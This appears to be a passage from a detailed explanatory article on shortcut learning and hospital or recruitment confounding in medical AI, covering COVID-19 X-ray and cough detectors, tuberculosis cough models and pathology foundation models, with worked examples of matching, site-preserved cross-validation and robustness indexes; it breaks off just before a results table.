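DeGrave and colleagues used three methods to examine their finished detectors. They began with attribution maps, which give each pixel a score for its contribution to a prediction. Their method, Expected Gradients, defines the score of pixel *i* in image *x* as

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ].

Here *f* is the model's output, x′ is a random COVID-negative image from the training data, α is a random number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over many draws. The computer blends the two images, measures how much slightly brightening the pixel would change the output, and multiplies this by the difference between the two images at that pixel. For a model that is a weighted sum of pixels, the score is the pixel's weight times the difference between its brightness and its average brightness in the negative images.

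Some maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the left/right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges and corners of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in those places. But a map shows only where the model is sensitive, so a highlighted shoulder could mean that the model uses the patient's position, the exposure at the edge of the image or something else.

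Their second method generated altered images. They trained one network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and another to do the reverse. They trained two more networks to distinguish the altered images from real ones, which forced the alterations to be realistic. An image passed through both of the first two networks also had to come back nearly unchanged, which discouraged needless alterations.

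The translators made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, so the data contained real signs of the disease. They also added or removed markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the borders. The detectors usually classified an altered image as the opposite of the original, so the translators had changed at least some features the detectors used. But they changed many features at once, so the result doesn't show how much the detectors relied on the lungs rather than the markers.

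Editing one feature at a time can show whether a model relies on it. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image and, as a control, swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers divided the positive patient's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280, and none of the random patches lowered them as much. It multiplied the negative patient's odds by about a million, an increase that only four of the 1,000 patches exceeded. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

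These edits are the most direct evidence that the detectors used a collection signature, because they left the patient's lungs unchanged. They don't show how much of the overall performance depended on markers or shoulders, since each figure comes from a single image.

A different approach is to check a dataset for known signatures before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate the positive images from the negative ones, that property is a possible shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular early dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, a newer tool that automatically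 screens large collections and suggests images for people to check. Both methods can miss a signature that nobody thought to look for.

### Why external tests are hard to interpret

A model can pass an external test by using a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, and both kinds worked well on outside data. If, in both places, more of the COVID-19 patients are men or staff X-ray sicker patients from the front, a detector can use sex or beam direction to do well in both. Patients' shoulder position also differed in the same direction in the two datasets.

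They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because half of it disappeared on outside data and shortcuts of this kind could explain part of the rest. The conclusion is plausible, but they didn't measure how much these shortcuts contributed.

A drop in performance isn't enough to identify its cause. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on each of four public datasets and tested them on all four. The table gives the AUCs for one type, DenseNet-161, averaged over six labels such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. MIMIC-CXR comes from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from NIH and PadChest from Spain.

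| Training data | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.879 | 0.501 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| CheXpert | 0.561 | 0.848 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.652 | 0.516 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.578 | 0.646 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

Rafferty and Rajan also trained a DenseNet-161 from scratch to identify which dataset each image came from. It was correct for all of the MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 images, 99.9% of the PadChest ones and 89.7% of the CheXpert ones. All the images showed the same view of the chest, so the model can't have used the view to tell the datasets apart. The people who prepared the datasets for release reduced the resolution and adjusted the contrast in different ways, which may be part of what the model detected.

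Each diagnostic model was trained on only one dataset, so it could not have learned to use these signatures to tell which source has more disease. The drops may have occurred because the model learned shortcuts within its own hospital, or because the new images differed too much from its training images.

The labels are another possible cause. Two radiologists each checked 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, and agreed with only 49 to 59% of the labels. A model that has learned one dataset's labelling errors will score lower on a dataset with different errors, even if it is no worse at interpreting the X-rays.

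Rafferty and Rajan concluded that the pair of datasets matters more than the type of network, but their results are less clear-cut. For models trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.88 across the seven network types. They trained each network with a single random seed, so some of this spread may be due to chance, and the individual numbers in the table are weak evidence.

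Performance doesn't always drop on data from other sources. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the same source as the model's training data, and 0.81, 0.82 and 0.79 on three outside datasets with different patients and scanners. The model detected only about half of the COVID-19 cases at its fixed threshold. An AUC near 0.8 is probably a more realistic estimate of how well X-rays can detect COVID-19 than the near-perfect scores of 2020.

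DeGrave and his co-author Joseph Janizek told Physics World that every institution contributing to a new dataset should include both positive and negative patients. That avoids complete confounding, but the share of positive patients can still differ between institutions, as it did between NIH and Mount Sinai.

### Chest drains and edited X-rays

Pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on an X-ray. A model can learn to rely on the drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier network trained on ChestX-ray14 had an AUC of 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without.

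A chest drain is a shortcut but not a collection signature, because it is in the image as a result of a doctor having already found the disease, whichever scanner was used. Other hospitals also use drains to treat pneumothorax, so an external test may not expose a model that relies on them, and balancing the labels across hospitals wouldn't either. The model needs to be tested on patients who haven't been treated yet, since they are the ones who need a diagnosis. Portable scanners are a mixed case, because the look of the image depends on the machine but the decision to use one depends on how ill the patient is.

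Pedersen and colleagues looked for both kinds of shortcut in MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text. They attached 17 linear probes at successive depths of its image network and trained each probe to predict a disease, leaving the network unchanged. They compared the probes' confidence, meaning how far the predicted probability was from 0.5, between groups of patients. Their expectations came from earlier work with artificial shortcuts, in which noise spread over the whole image affected confidence in early layers and a small coloured square affected it in late ones.

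For pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, confidence was similar across the groups until the 13th of the 16 blocks. After that, it was higher for healthy patients with a drain than for those without one, which fits a small, local shortcut. In PadChest, confidence rose at the third block, which would fit a difference in noise between two makes of scanner. But one make had only four patients with pneumothorax in the test set, and its images also had an "R" in the corner, so Pedersen and colleagues left the cause open. For enlarged hearts, they found no clear sign that the make of scanner mattered.

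Differences in confidence are indirect evidence, because patients with and without drains differ in other ways. The gap in AUC between the two groups was also small (0.840 against 0.812), and the labels had missed a drain in three of the five images the team inspected.

Synthetic edits let researchers compare X-rays of the same patient with and without a disease, instead of comparing different patients. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) combined two existing image generators into a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. When the team added one disease at a time to normal X-rays, four pretrained models' predictions for other diseases rose as well. In Ark+, the model least affected, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile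 points.

Some of these increases may have been correct. When the team used the tool to add fluid to the lungs, it also enlarged the heart in 92% of cases. For the other diseases, it did so in 35 to 50%. The generator was also trained on X-rays from a single Boston hospital, so an edit could add features typical of that hospital's images along with the disease. Passing the same X-rays through the generator without adding a disease would show how much of the change comes from the editing itself.

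Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on a mixture of real and edited images. On outside data, its AUC was 1 to 11% higher for five of the six diseases than that of a model trained only on the same real images. The new model also learned a shortcut from the edits. Each edited image had been given only one disease, so the model predicted a second disease too rarely when it detected a first.

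## COVID-19 from recordings of coughs

The way a study recruits people can also leave a collection signature. For the COVID-19 X-ray detectors of 2020, the images of infected and uninfected patients came from different datasets. In studies of coughs and voices, infected and uninfected people often came from different groups of volunteers, and a recording can reveal a speaker's age, accent and state of health.

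By July 2022, 93 published papers had reported evidence that software could detect COVID-19 from sound, and 44 of them gave a score above 0.90. The UK government commissioned a large study to check such claims. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) analysed recordings from 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had a positive PCR test. With a random split, the best model had an AUC of 0.846. When infected people were compared with uninfected people of similar age with similar symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.619.

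The participants recorded themselves on their own phones and computers. They read out a sentence about afternoon tea, breathed out sharply three times, coughed once, and then coughed three times. Both figures are for the spoken sentence, which gave better results than the coughs.

### Two routes into the study

*A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (Budd, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes two sources of participants. One was Test and Trace, the public testing service, which people used mainly if they had symptoms, had met an infected person or had a positive rapid test. The other was REACT-1, a survey that tested a random sample of England's population. A random sample contains few infected people, so the researchers relied on Test and Trace for positive cases, and at first invited mainly those of its users who had tested positive.

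Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, counted the 37,018 participants with complete data up to late November 2021:

| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |

Each route is a batch, and route is almost completely confounded with COVID-19 status. A rule that used only the route would have an AUC of 0.97.

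A model doesn't receive the recruitment route as an input, but it can detect differences linked to it. About 95% of the Test and Trace participants had symptoms, against 22% of those from the survey. The median age of infected participants was also 12 years lower than that of uninfected participants. Many people from Test and Trace already knew their result when they recorded, and Budd and colleagues warn that this may have affected their emotions, their behaviour and where they recorded.

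Earlier datasets had similar problems. Pigoli and colleagues point out that one well-known study, whose model had an AUC of 0.80, took its uninfected participants from countries where few people had the virus. The model may therefore have learned to recognise accents.

### From recruitment to symptoms to sound

COVID-19 causes symptoms, some of which change how a person sounds. Recruitment strengthened this link between infection and sound. People who were infected but felt well had little reason to get tested, so Test and Trace rarely recruited them. People with an ordinary cold could get a test, but were unlikely to be invited if it was negative. Most uninfected participants came from the survey instead, and most of those felt well.

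Statisticians call enrolment a collider here, meaning a common effect of two other things, in this case infection and symptoms. Looking only at people who enrolled changes the correlation between the two. Coppock and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that asks one yes/no question, whether the person has any symptoms:

| | Infected people with symptoms | Uninfected people with symptoms | AUC of the question |
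|---|---|---|---|
| Study participants | 96% | 27% | 0.85 |
| General population (illustration) | 65% | 20% | 0.73 |

On the study's participants, the question does as well as the best audio model. A model could therefore reach about 0.85 by detecting illness of any kind, without detecting anything specific to COVID-19.

### Matching infected and uninfected people

Matching makes the infected and uninfected people in a test set alike in every characteristic that the researchers have recorded and choose to match on, such as age and whether they have a cough.

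| Group | Infected | Not infected | Kept from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, cough | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Under 50, no cough | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 50 or over, cough | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| 50 or over, no cough | 15 | 45 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 50 |

1. Sort the participants into groups, one for each combination of age and cough.
2. In each group, find the smaller of the two counts.
3. Keep that many infected and that many uninfected people, chosen at random, and discard the rest.
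4. Test the model on the people who are left.

Before matching, a rule that classifies everyone with a cough as infected correctly classifies 75 of the 100 infected people and 75 of the 100 uninfected people, so its AUC is 0.75. After matching, 25 of the 50 people in each group have a cough, so the rule's AUC is 0.50. The AUC of a rule based on age drops from 0.60 to 0.50.

A real sign of infection still predicts infection after matching. Suppose that in every group, 60% of the infected have some change in their voice and 60% of the uninfected don't. A model that uses only this change has an AUC of 0.60 both before and after matching. A model that ranks people by cough first and by the change second drops from 0.79 to 0.55, because the cough still decides the order of half the pairs but no longer predicts infection. Matching also shrinks the test set, here to half its original size.

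Coppock and colleagues matched infected people with uninfected people on route, gender, ten-year age band and six yes/no items: cough, sore throat, shortness of breath, runny or blocked nose, asthma, and any symptom. This reduced a test set of 11,121 people to 907 infected and 907 uninfected. The table gives the AUCs of their strongest type of model, a neural network they first trained on about two million general audio clips.

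| Recording | Random split | Designed test | Matched test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.619 |
| Three coughs | 0.809 | 0.750 | 0.577 |
| One cough | 0.790 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Breathing out | 0.750 | 0.701 | 0.581 |

The designed test was meant to be hard. It included places, first languages and ethnic groups missing from the training data, and extra people who broke the usual pattern, such as older people with the virus. The matched test is a subset of the designed test, and both columns come from the same trained model, so differences in training can't explain the drop between them.

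The model also did well on people who joined after the training data ended, with an AUC of 0.818, but the AUC fell to 0.621 when the team matched those participants too. Testing on data from new places or later dates doesn't expose the problem if recruitment still links symptoms to infection.

Training on matched data hardly helped. The AUC rose to 0.635 on the first matched test and fell to 0.604 on the later one. The matched training set was only a fifth the size of the other, but the result suggests that even without the shortcut, the model would not have learned a strong signal.

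The matched test is also biased. Only 164 infected people came through the survey, so at least 743 of the 907 infected people in the matched set came from Test and Trace. Because 93% of the set had symptoms, the test mostly measures whether a model can tell COVID-19 from other illnesses, which is harder than telling sick people from healthy ones.

### Asking people instead of recording them

Pigoli and colleagues compared a simpler audio model with a logistic regression that used only participants' details, such as age and symptoms.

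| Test set | Audio | Recorded details |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Designed | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Matched | 0.60 | 0.59 |

This comparison takes almost no effort, and the first row alone would have been a warning, because an audio AUC of 0.80 isn't impressive if a short questionnaire gets 0.95 on the same people.

The 0.59 in the last row is odd, because matching should have made the details useless. The likely reason is that the team didn't match on fever, headache, fatigue, or loss of smell or taste, so these could still differ between the infected and the uninfected.

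Coppock and colleagues also simulated a more realistic use. They drew a test set in which 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, as in the illustration above, and matched the two groups by age and gender. A classifier that used symptoms and personal details had an AUC of 0.757, the audio model had 0.733, and the two combined had 0.787. On another research group's dataset, the gap between symptoms and sound was wider, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.68.

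The combination's gain of 0.03 is small but too large to be chance, so the paper's title slightly overstates its results. But the gain may not come from a sound of COVID-19. The symptom classifier didn't use fever or loss of smell, and a longer questionnaire might have matched the combination. The researchers also don't list route among what they balanced in this test set, so traces of it may have helped the audio model.

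Whether a gain like this matters depends on what mistakes cost. Coppock and colleagues measure the value of a test in infections prevented. Let π be the share of people infected, R the number of infections prevented by isolating one infected person, and ε the cost of isolating anyone, expressed in infections. If a false negative does no extra harm, the average value of one test is

π × sensitivity × (R − ε) − (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × ε.

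For the yes/no question in the general population, with a sensitivity of 0.65, a specificity of 0.80, π = 0.02 and R = 1, a thousand tests are worth about 9 prevented infections if ε is 0.02. If ε is 0.2, they do net harm equivalent to about 29 extra infections, because so many healthy people have to isolate. Adding audio to the symptom classifier increased its value for some choices of π, R and ε and reduced it for others.

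### Are symptoms a fair cue?

A cough is a symptom of COVID-19, not a flaw in the data, so a model could arguably use it just as doctors use symptoms.

A model that detects symptoms can help detect infection if the two are related in the same way where people will use the model. In this study, the relationship differed from that in the population, so the same yes/no question has an AUC of 0.85 in the study and 0.73 in the population. In a clinic where every patient has a cough, detecting a cough doesn't help a doctor identify who is infected. The relationship also changes over time, since colds are seasonal and coughs were less prominent with later variants.

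Even where the link holds, a model that detects only the symptoms people already know about is no more useful than asking them. Exceptions include monitoring a room without questioning anyone and screening people who have a reason to lie. But most of the proposed uses were apps, which can ask users about their symptoms.

### What the remaining 0.619 may contain

After matching, the AUC is still clearly above 0.5 (95% confidence interval 0.594 to 0.644). Some of the remaining signal may be a real effect of the virus on the voice. It may also come from confounders that nobody documented, such as background noise or unreported symptoms, or from documented ones that the team didn't match on.

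A model could have learned the date of a recording instead of signs of infection. Test and Trace participants with a positive result received invitations from March 2021, but apart from a small pilot, those with a negative result received none until September. The survey had moved to a new website in August. The team copied the recording settings to the new site and compared sound files from both, so a large difference between them is unlikely. But the matching didn't include date, and a neural network might detect a difference too small for those checks to find.

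Coppock and colleagues tried two ways of estimating how much of the remainder is confounding. In one, they replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. If the model had relied on a sound that only infected people make, the AUC should have dropped to 0.50. For their simpler audio model it dropped from 0.60 to 0.55, which they take as a sign of some confounding. I hesitate to read much into this, because a model that relied on hoarseness would also stay above 0.50 if hoarseness were more common in COVID-19 than in colds.

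In the other method, they deliberately trained a model too weak to learn a subtle sign of disease, and removed everyone it classified correctly. The strong model's balanced accuracy on the rest was 0.51, about the level of guessing. However, this filtering may also have removed people in whom real signs of the virus were easy to hear. The team used a separate task, telling coughs from laughs, to decide how weak the model had to be, but they call the results of both methods inconclusive.

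*Towards Reliable Respiratory Disease Diagnosis Based on Cough Sounds and Vision Transformers* (Wang, Bu and colleagues, 2024) reports AUCs from 0.59 to 0.71 for many models trained and tested on the matched data using only coughs, so a better model can exceed 0.619 on the same recordings. But a better model is also better at detecting unmeasured confounders, so the higher AUC doesn't show whether it detects COVID-19 or a confounder. The question still matters because researchers continue to use the dataset, for example in *RespiraMFM* (2026), which presents a foundation model for respiratory disease.

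Pigoli and colleagues advise future studies to watch for such imbalances during recruitment and to make an extra effort to enroll the missing groups. Here that would have meant enrolling more people who had symptoms but tested negative.

### The same problem with tuberculosis

Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, found similar faults in models that screen for tuberculosis. They rebuilt a leading model from a competition whose data came from several countries, which used different phones and had different rates of the disease. The model predicted higher risk for people from countries with more tuberculosis, whether or not they had it. Among people without the disease, a country's average predicted risk rose by 1.2 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence.

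A second model reduced this to 0.33. The team balanced its training data by country and diagnosis together, but they also changed the network and the range of sound frequencies, so the balancing may not account for the whole reduction.

They also compared audio with a simple questionnaire. Their best audio model, trained on recordings from Zambia, had an AUC of 0.76 on the Zambian data and 0.58 on the competition data. A logistic regression on questionnaire answers such as age, HIV status and weight loss had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.66 respectively. Audio did better than the questionnaire on one outside test, which used deliberate coughs recorded in Kenya (0.74 against 0.65), but its results varied much more from one dataset to another.

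The Zambian data also made it possible to test the recording device's effect directly, because several devices often recorded the same person at the same time. Models generally did worse on a device they hadn't been trained on, even though the patients and their illness were the same. Training on three phones together gave an AUC of 0.732 on a professional recorder. Training on one phone gave 0.655 to 0.725, depending on the phone, so the best single phone did nearly as well as all three.

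## Hospital signatures in microscope slides of tumours

Pathologists diagnose nearly all cancers by looking at thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A laboratory freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin, slices it, stains it with haematoxylin (blue-purple) and eosin (pink), and scans the result. Each laboratory has its own recipes and machines, so a digital slide can show which laboratory made it.

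TCGA, whose uneven mixture of centres also distorted the study of microbial DNA, holds over 20,000 microscope slides of tumours. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which site had submitted a slide. They used data from over 3,000 patients with six types of cancer, and trained a separate network for each type so that no network could use the type of cancer to identify the site. A pathologist outlined the tumour on each slide to keep pen marks out of the data. The AUC for distinguishing one site from the rest, averaged over the sites, ranged from 0.964 for squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 for kidney cancer.

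Most of the signature must come from something other than differences between the hospitals' patients, though these could also make the tumours look different. When the team gave a network only the patients' clinical details, such as age, ancestry and stage, its average AUC for predicting the site was 0.623.

### Colour and texture

Howard and colleagues measured the distribution of red, green and blue values in each slide, and its texture, which describes how the brightness of a pixel relates to that of its neighbours. Every property they measured varied between sites. In breast cancer, the features that the site-recognising network had learned varied along a range from slides that were mostly blue-purple to slides that were mostly pink.

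Pathology researchers often use stain normalisation, which adjusts a slide's colours to match a reference. It reduced some of the colour differences between sites but hardly affected texture. Networks could still identify a slide's site after every version the team tried, including conversion to greyscale, with an average AUC above 0.85 in each of the six cancers.

To test how small a colour difference a network can detect, the team took slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh, and raised the hue, saturation and brightness of slides from 23 of the 69 patients by up to 5%. A network identified the altered slides with an AUC of 1.00, and the most effective normalisation lowered this only to 0.934. The drop resembles the one for real sites, which suggests that staining is a large part of the real signature, though other causes, such as the scanner or image compression, could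 also contribute.

### Keeping each hospital in one fold

Howard and colleagues then measured how much the signature had inflated the scores of other predictions. They trained networks to predict 58 features of patients and tumours, and tested them with two kinds of three-fold cross-validation, in which the slides are divided into three parts, or folds. In the usual kind, slides from one site can be in both the training and the test folds. In the other, called preserved-site cross-validation, all of a site's slides are in the same fold, so the network is never tested on a site it trained on.

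Of the 56 features that the networks could predict under the usual procedure, 51 had a lower AUC when whole sites stayed together, and 20 were no longer detectable. The average drop over all 58 was 0.069. The table gives six examples:

| Prediction | Cancer | Usual AUC | AUC with whole sites held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progression within three years | Lung, squamous | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| No progression within three years | Head and neck | 0.614 | 0.548 |
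| Stage | Lung, adenocarcinoma | 0.599 | 0.521 |
| *RHOA* mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *PIK3R1* mutation | Lung, squamous | 0.614 | 0.386 |
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |

Performance dropped little or not at all for features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade. The same was true for some mutations, including *BRAF* in bowel cancer, which earlier models had also predicted in outside data. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the individual figures for rare mutations are unreliable. An AUC of 0.386 is worse than guessing, and can occur by chance with only a handful of patients.

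Assigning sites to folds at random would often put most of the patients with some feature into one fold. The team therefore searched for the most even assignment by quadratic programming, which minimises a sum of squares under constraints. Let m(s,c) be 1 if site *s* is in fold *c* and 0 otherwise, let n(s,f) be the number of patients at site *s* with label *f*, and let N(f) be the total number with that label. With *k* folds, the quantity to minimise is

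Σ over c and f of [ Σₛ m(s,c) n(s,f) − N(f)/k ]²,

where each site must be in exactly one fold. Suppose five hospitals supply these patients:

| Hospital | Mutation | No mutation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 |
| B | 10 | 90 |
| C | 25 | 75 |
| D | 15 | 85 |
| E | 40 | 160 |

Three equal folds would each have 40 patients with the mutation and 160 without. Putting A with B, C with D, and E alone gives exactly these numbers, so the sum is 0. Swapping B and D puts two folds off by 5 in both columns, and the sum is 100.

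The method can't help much when a label occurs at few sites. If hospital A had 100 of the 120 mutations, a network tested on A's fold would have at most 20 examples of the mutation to learn from. If A had all of them, which is complete confounding again, that network would have none to learn from and the other two folds would have none to test on. In the real data, the assignment was perfect for 32 of the 58 features, but for seven it was off by more than ten patients in some fold. All seven were in bowel cancer, where fewer sites had contributed. For one of them, a single fold held over three quarters of the patients because one organisation had supplied most of the samples with a known result.

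Holding out whole hospitals for testing makes the score more accurate, but it doesn't change what a network learns from the hospitals it trains on. It can also hide a real association that exists at only one hospital.

### Foundation models still encode the hospital

Since about 2023, most pathology researchers have stopped training networks from scratch. They cut slides into small square patches, turn each patch into an embedding with a foundation model, and train a simple classifier on the embeddings. Developers pretrain the foundation models on up to millions of unlabelled slides, so the models might have seen slides from enough laboratories to ignore the differences between them.

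Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested nine models in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* and found that the models' features still reveal which hospital a slide came from. Linear probes trained and tested on different patients predicted the hospital almost perfectly for slides from two Dutch hospitals, and with over 90% accuracy for most models on slides from five TCGA sites. After stain normalisation, accuracy for most models was still above 97% on the Dutch slides and above 80% on the TCGA slides.

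They also tested whether a classifier would use the signature by training probes to recognise tumour patches from the two Dutch hospitals. Each training set had 30,000 patches, half of them tumour. The first hospital supplied half of the tumour patches in the balanced set and 67%, 83% or 100% in the others. The test set had the opposite pattern, with every tumour patch from the second hospital and every normal patch from the first, so a rule based only on the hospital would get every patch wrong. Accuracy was above 90% after balanced training, dropped markedly when the first hospital supplied 83% of the tumour patches, and was below 50% when it supplied all of them.

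The result at 83% is the most informative because the classifiers still partly relied on the hospital rule even though 5,000 of the 30,000 training patches contradicted it. Newer models such as Virchow and UNI were somewhat less affected than older ones, even though the hospital was easier to identify from their embeddings.

### Counting neighbours

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, looked at which patches lie close together in a model's space of embeddings. They chose five cancers (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and five centres from TCGA. Not every centre had supplied every cancer, but 20 of the 25 combinations existed. From each they took ten slides and from each slide ten patches of regular tissue, 2,000 patches in all.

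For each patch, they found the *k* = 50 patches with the most similar embeddings. Their robustness index is

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts summed over all patches. Suppose that the 50 neighbours of a breast cancer patch divide like this:

| | Same centre | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer | 25 | 5 |
| Other cancer | 15 | 5 |

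Of this patch's neighbours, 30 have the same cancer and 40 come from the same centre, so the patch alone would give an index of 0.75. The 25 neighbours that share both the cancer and the centre count in the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

Of ten public foundation models, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the first Virchow had 0.93, and Phikon-v2 had 0.74. Two patches picked at random from this dataset have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre. Random embeddings would therefore have an index of about 1, so nine of the ten models organised the patches by centre more than by cancer. In the ideal case, where every neighbour had the right cancer type and the centre played no role, a quarter of the neighbours would still come from the same centre by chance. The index would then be about 4, rather than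 rising without limit as de Jong and colleagues suggest.

A logistic regression on the embeddings predicted the centre with 93 to 99% accuracy, with Phikon-v2 highest at 99.3%. It predicted the cancer type with 69 to 83% accuracy. Predicting cancer type could be the harder task, because a small patch of normal tissue may not always contain enough information to identify the organ.

### Errors that come from the same centre

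The team also found a way to trace individual mistakes to the centre. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a patch the most common label among the most similar training patches, so researchers can look up which patches caused an error. For example, the classifier might label a breast patch from centre 1 "colon" because two of its three nearest neighbours are colon patches. If the centre played no role, those two should be equally likely to come from any centre that supplied colon slides.

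De Jong and colleagues measured how often a patch's closest misleading neighbours came from the patch's own centre. They used breast and colon cancer, the two types that all five centres had supplied, so the expected share was one fifth. The share was higher in every model, and for Phikon-v2 it was over 95%.

A logistic regression could in principle ignore the centre by giving no weight to the parts of the embedding that reveal it. But it was wrong more often on the patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of their centre. This suggests that the centre affects both classifiers, although some patches may be hard for any classifier.

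### PathoROB and its different index

In June 2026 BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, announced the journal publication of PathoROB, a larger benchmark that its researchers built with de Jong and others. It has about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 classes of tissue and tumour. All 20 models tested had shortcomings, and probes identified the hospital a patch came from with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

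PathoROB also reports a "robustness index", but its formula is different. It ignores neighbours that share both the class and the centre with the patch, and those that share neither. Let SO be the number of neighbours with the same class from another centre, and OS the number with another class from the same centre. The index is

SO / (SO + OS),

which runs from 0 to 1. For the breast cancer patch above, it is 5 / (5 + 15) = 0.25, while the 2025 index is 0.75 for the same neighbours. The two formulas agree only on where the balance lies. When SO equals OS, the older index is 1 and the newer one is 0.5.

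Virchow2 scores 1.2 on the older index and about 0.86 on the newer one, and biology dominates on both. The two indexes also use different datasets and numbers of neighbours, so no formula converts one published score into the other. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the 20 PathoROB scores range from 0.463 to 0.877. Most of these models, rather than one in ten, are above the balance point on average, but the average covers very different datasets. On lymph-node slides from Camelyon, a Dutch collection, Phikon-v2 scores 0.019, meaning that about 98% of the neighbours counted come from the same hospital but have a different diagnosis.

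### A margin for every patch

Many patches don't count towards the PathoROB index. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) points out that a patch's nearest neighbours often all share both its class and its centre, which makes SO and OS both zero. Depending on the model, only 10 to 46% of the Camelyon patches contributed to the score, so the index compares models on different patches.

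Their measure, CRoMa, searches further out until it has found five neighbours of each informative kind. If d(SO) is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same class from other centres, and d(OS) is the average distance to the five nearest with another class from the same centre, the margin is

CRoMa = [d(OS) − d(SO)] / [d(OS) + d(SO)].

With distances of 0.30 and 0.20, the margin is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2. A negative margin means that the patch is closer to the wrong diagnosis from its own hospital than to the right diagnosis from another hospital.

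On Camelyon, the median margin of the 20 pathology models ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and 13 models had a positive median. Every model had some patches with negative margins. The share of patches at or below zero was 9% for GenBio-PathFM, 13% for Virchow2 and 99% for Hibou-L. A general model trained on ordinary photographs, included for comparison, had a higher median (0.05) than 11 of the pathology models, but was worse than all of them at recognising tumours. Those 11 models seem to have learned a good deal about laboratories, as well as biology, from training on pathology slides.

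Grisi and colleagues also trained classifiers on increasingly confounded data, as Kömen and colleagues had done. Models with higher median margins lost less performance. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 on centres that supplied training data and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones. The PathoROB index predicted the losses on the training centres about equally well (0.86 to 0.92), so CRoMa isn't clearly better for ranking models. CRoMa can show which patches are at risk, but the team hasn't yet demonstrated that use on a single model.

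### Does size help?

According to BIFOLD, larger models trained on more diverse data did best on PathoROB, as did models trained on images together with text reports. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data. Larger models are usually trained on more data, so these results can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of data amount.

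Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared the size and robustness of twelve pathology models. They measured robustness by altering patches with noise, blur, stain changes and other distortions, then averaging each model's AUC over increasing strengths of distortion. The correlation between parameter count and robustness was weak, from 0.15 to 0.55 depending on the dataset. Robustness levelled off at around 300 to 600 million parameters, and models with over a billion did no better.

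A model can tolerate distortions such as blur and still arrange its embeddings by hospital. Phikon-v2 was among the most robust to distortions in their ranking, yet it is near the bottom on PathoROB, which measures robustness to hospital differences.

### Fine-tuning on the same tissue

Two groups changed the foundation models themselves in 2026. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten models, meaning that they continued the training briefly with a new goal. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. These are the results for four of the models:

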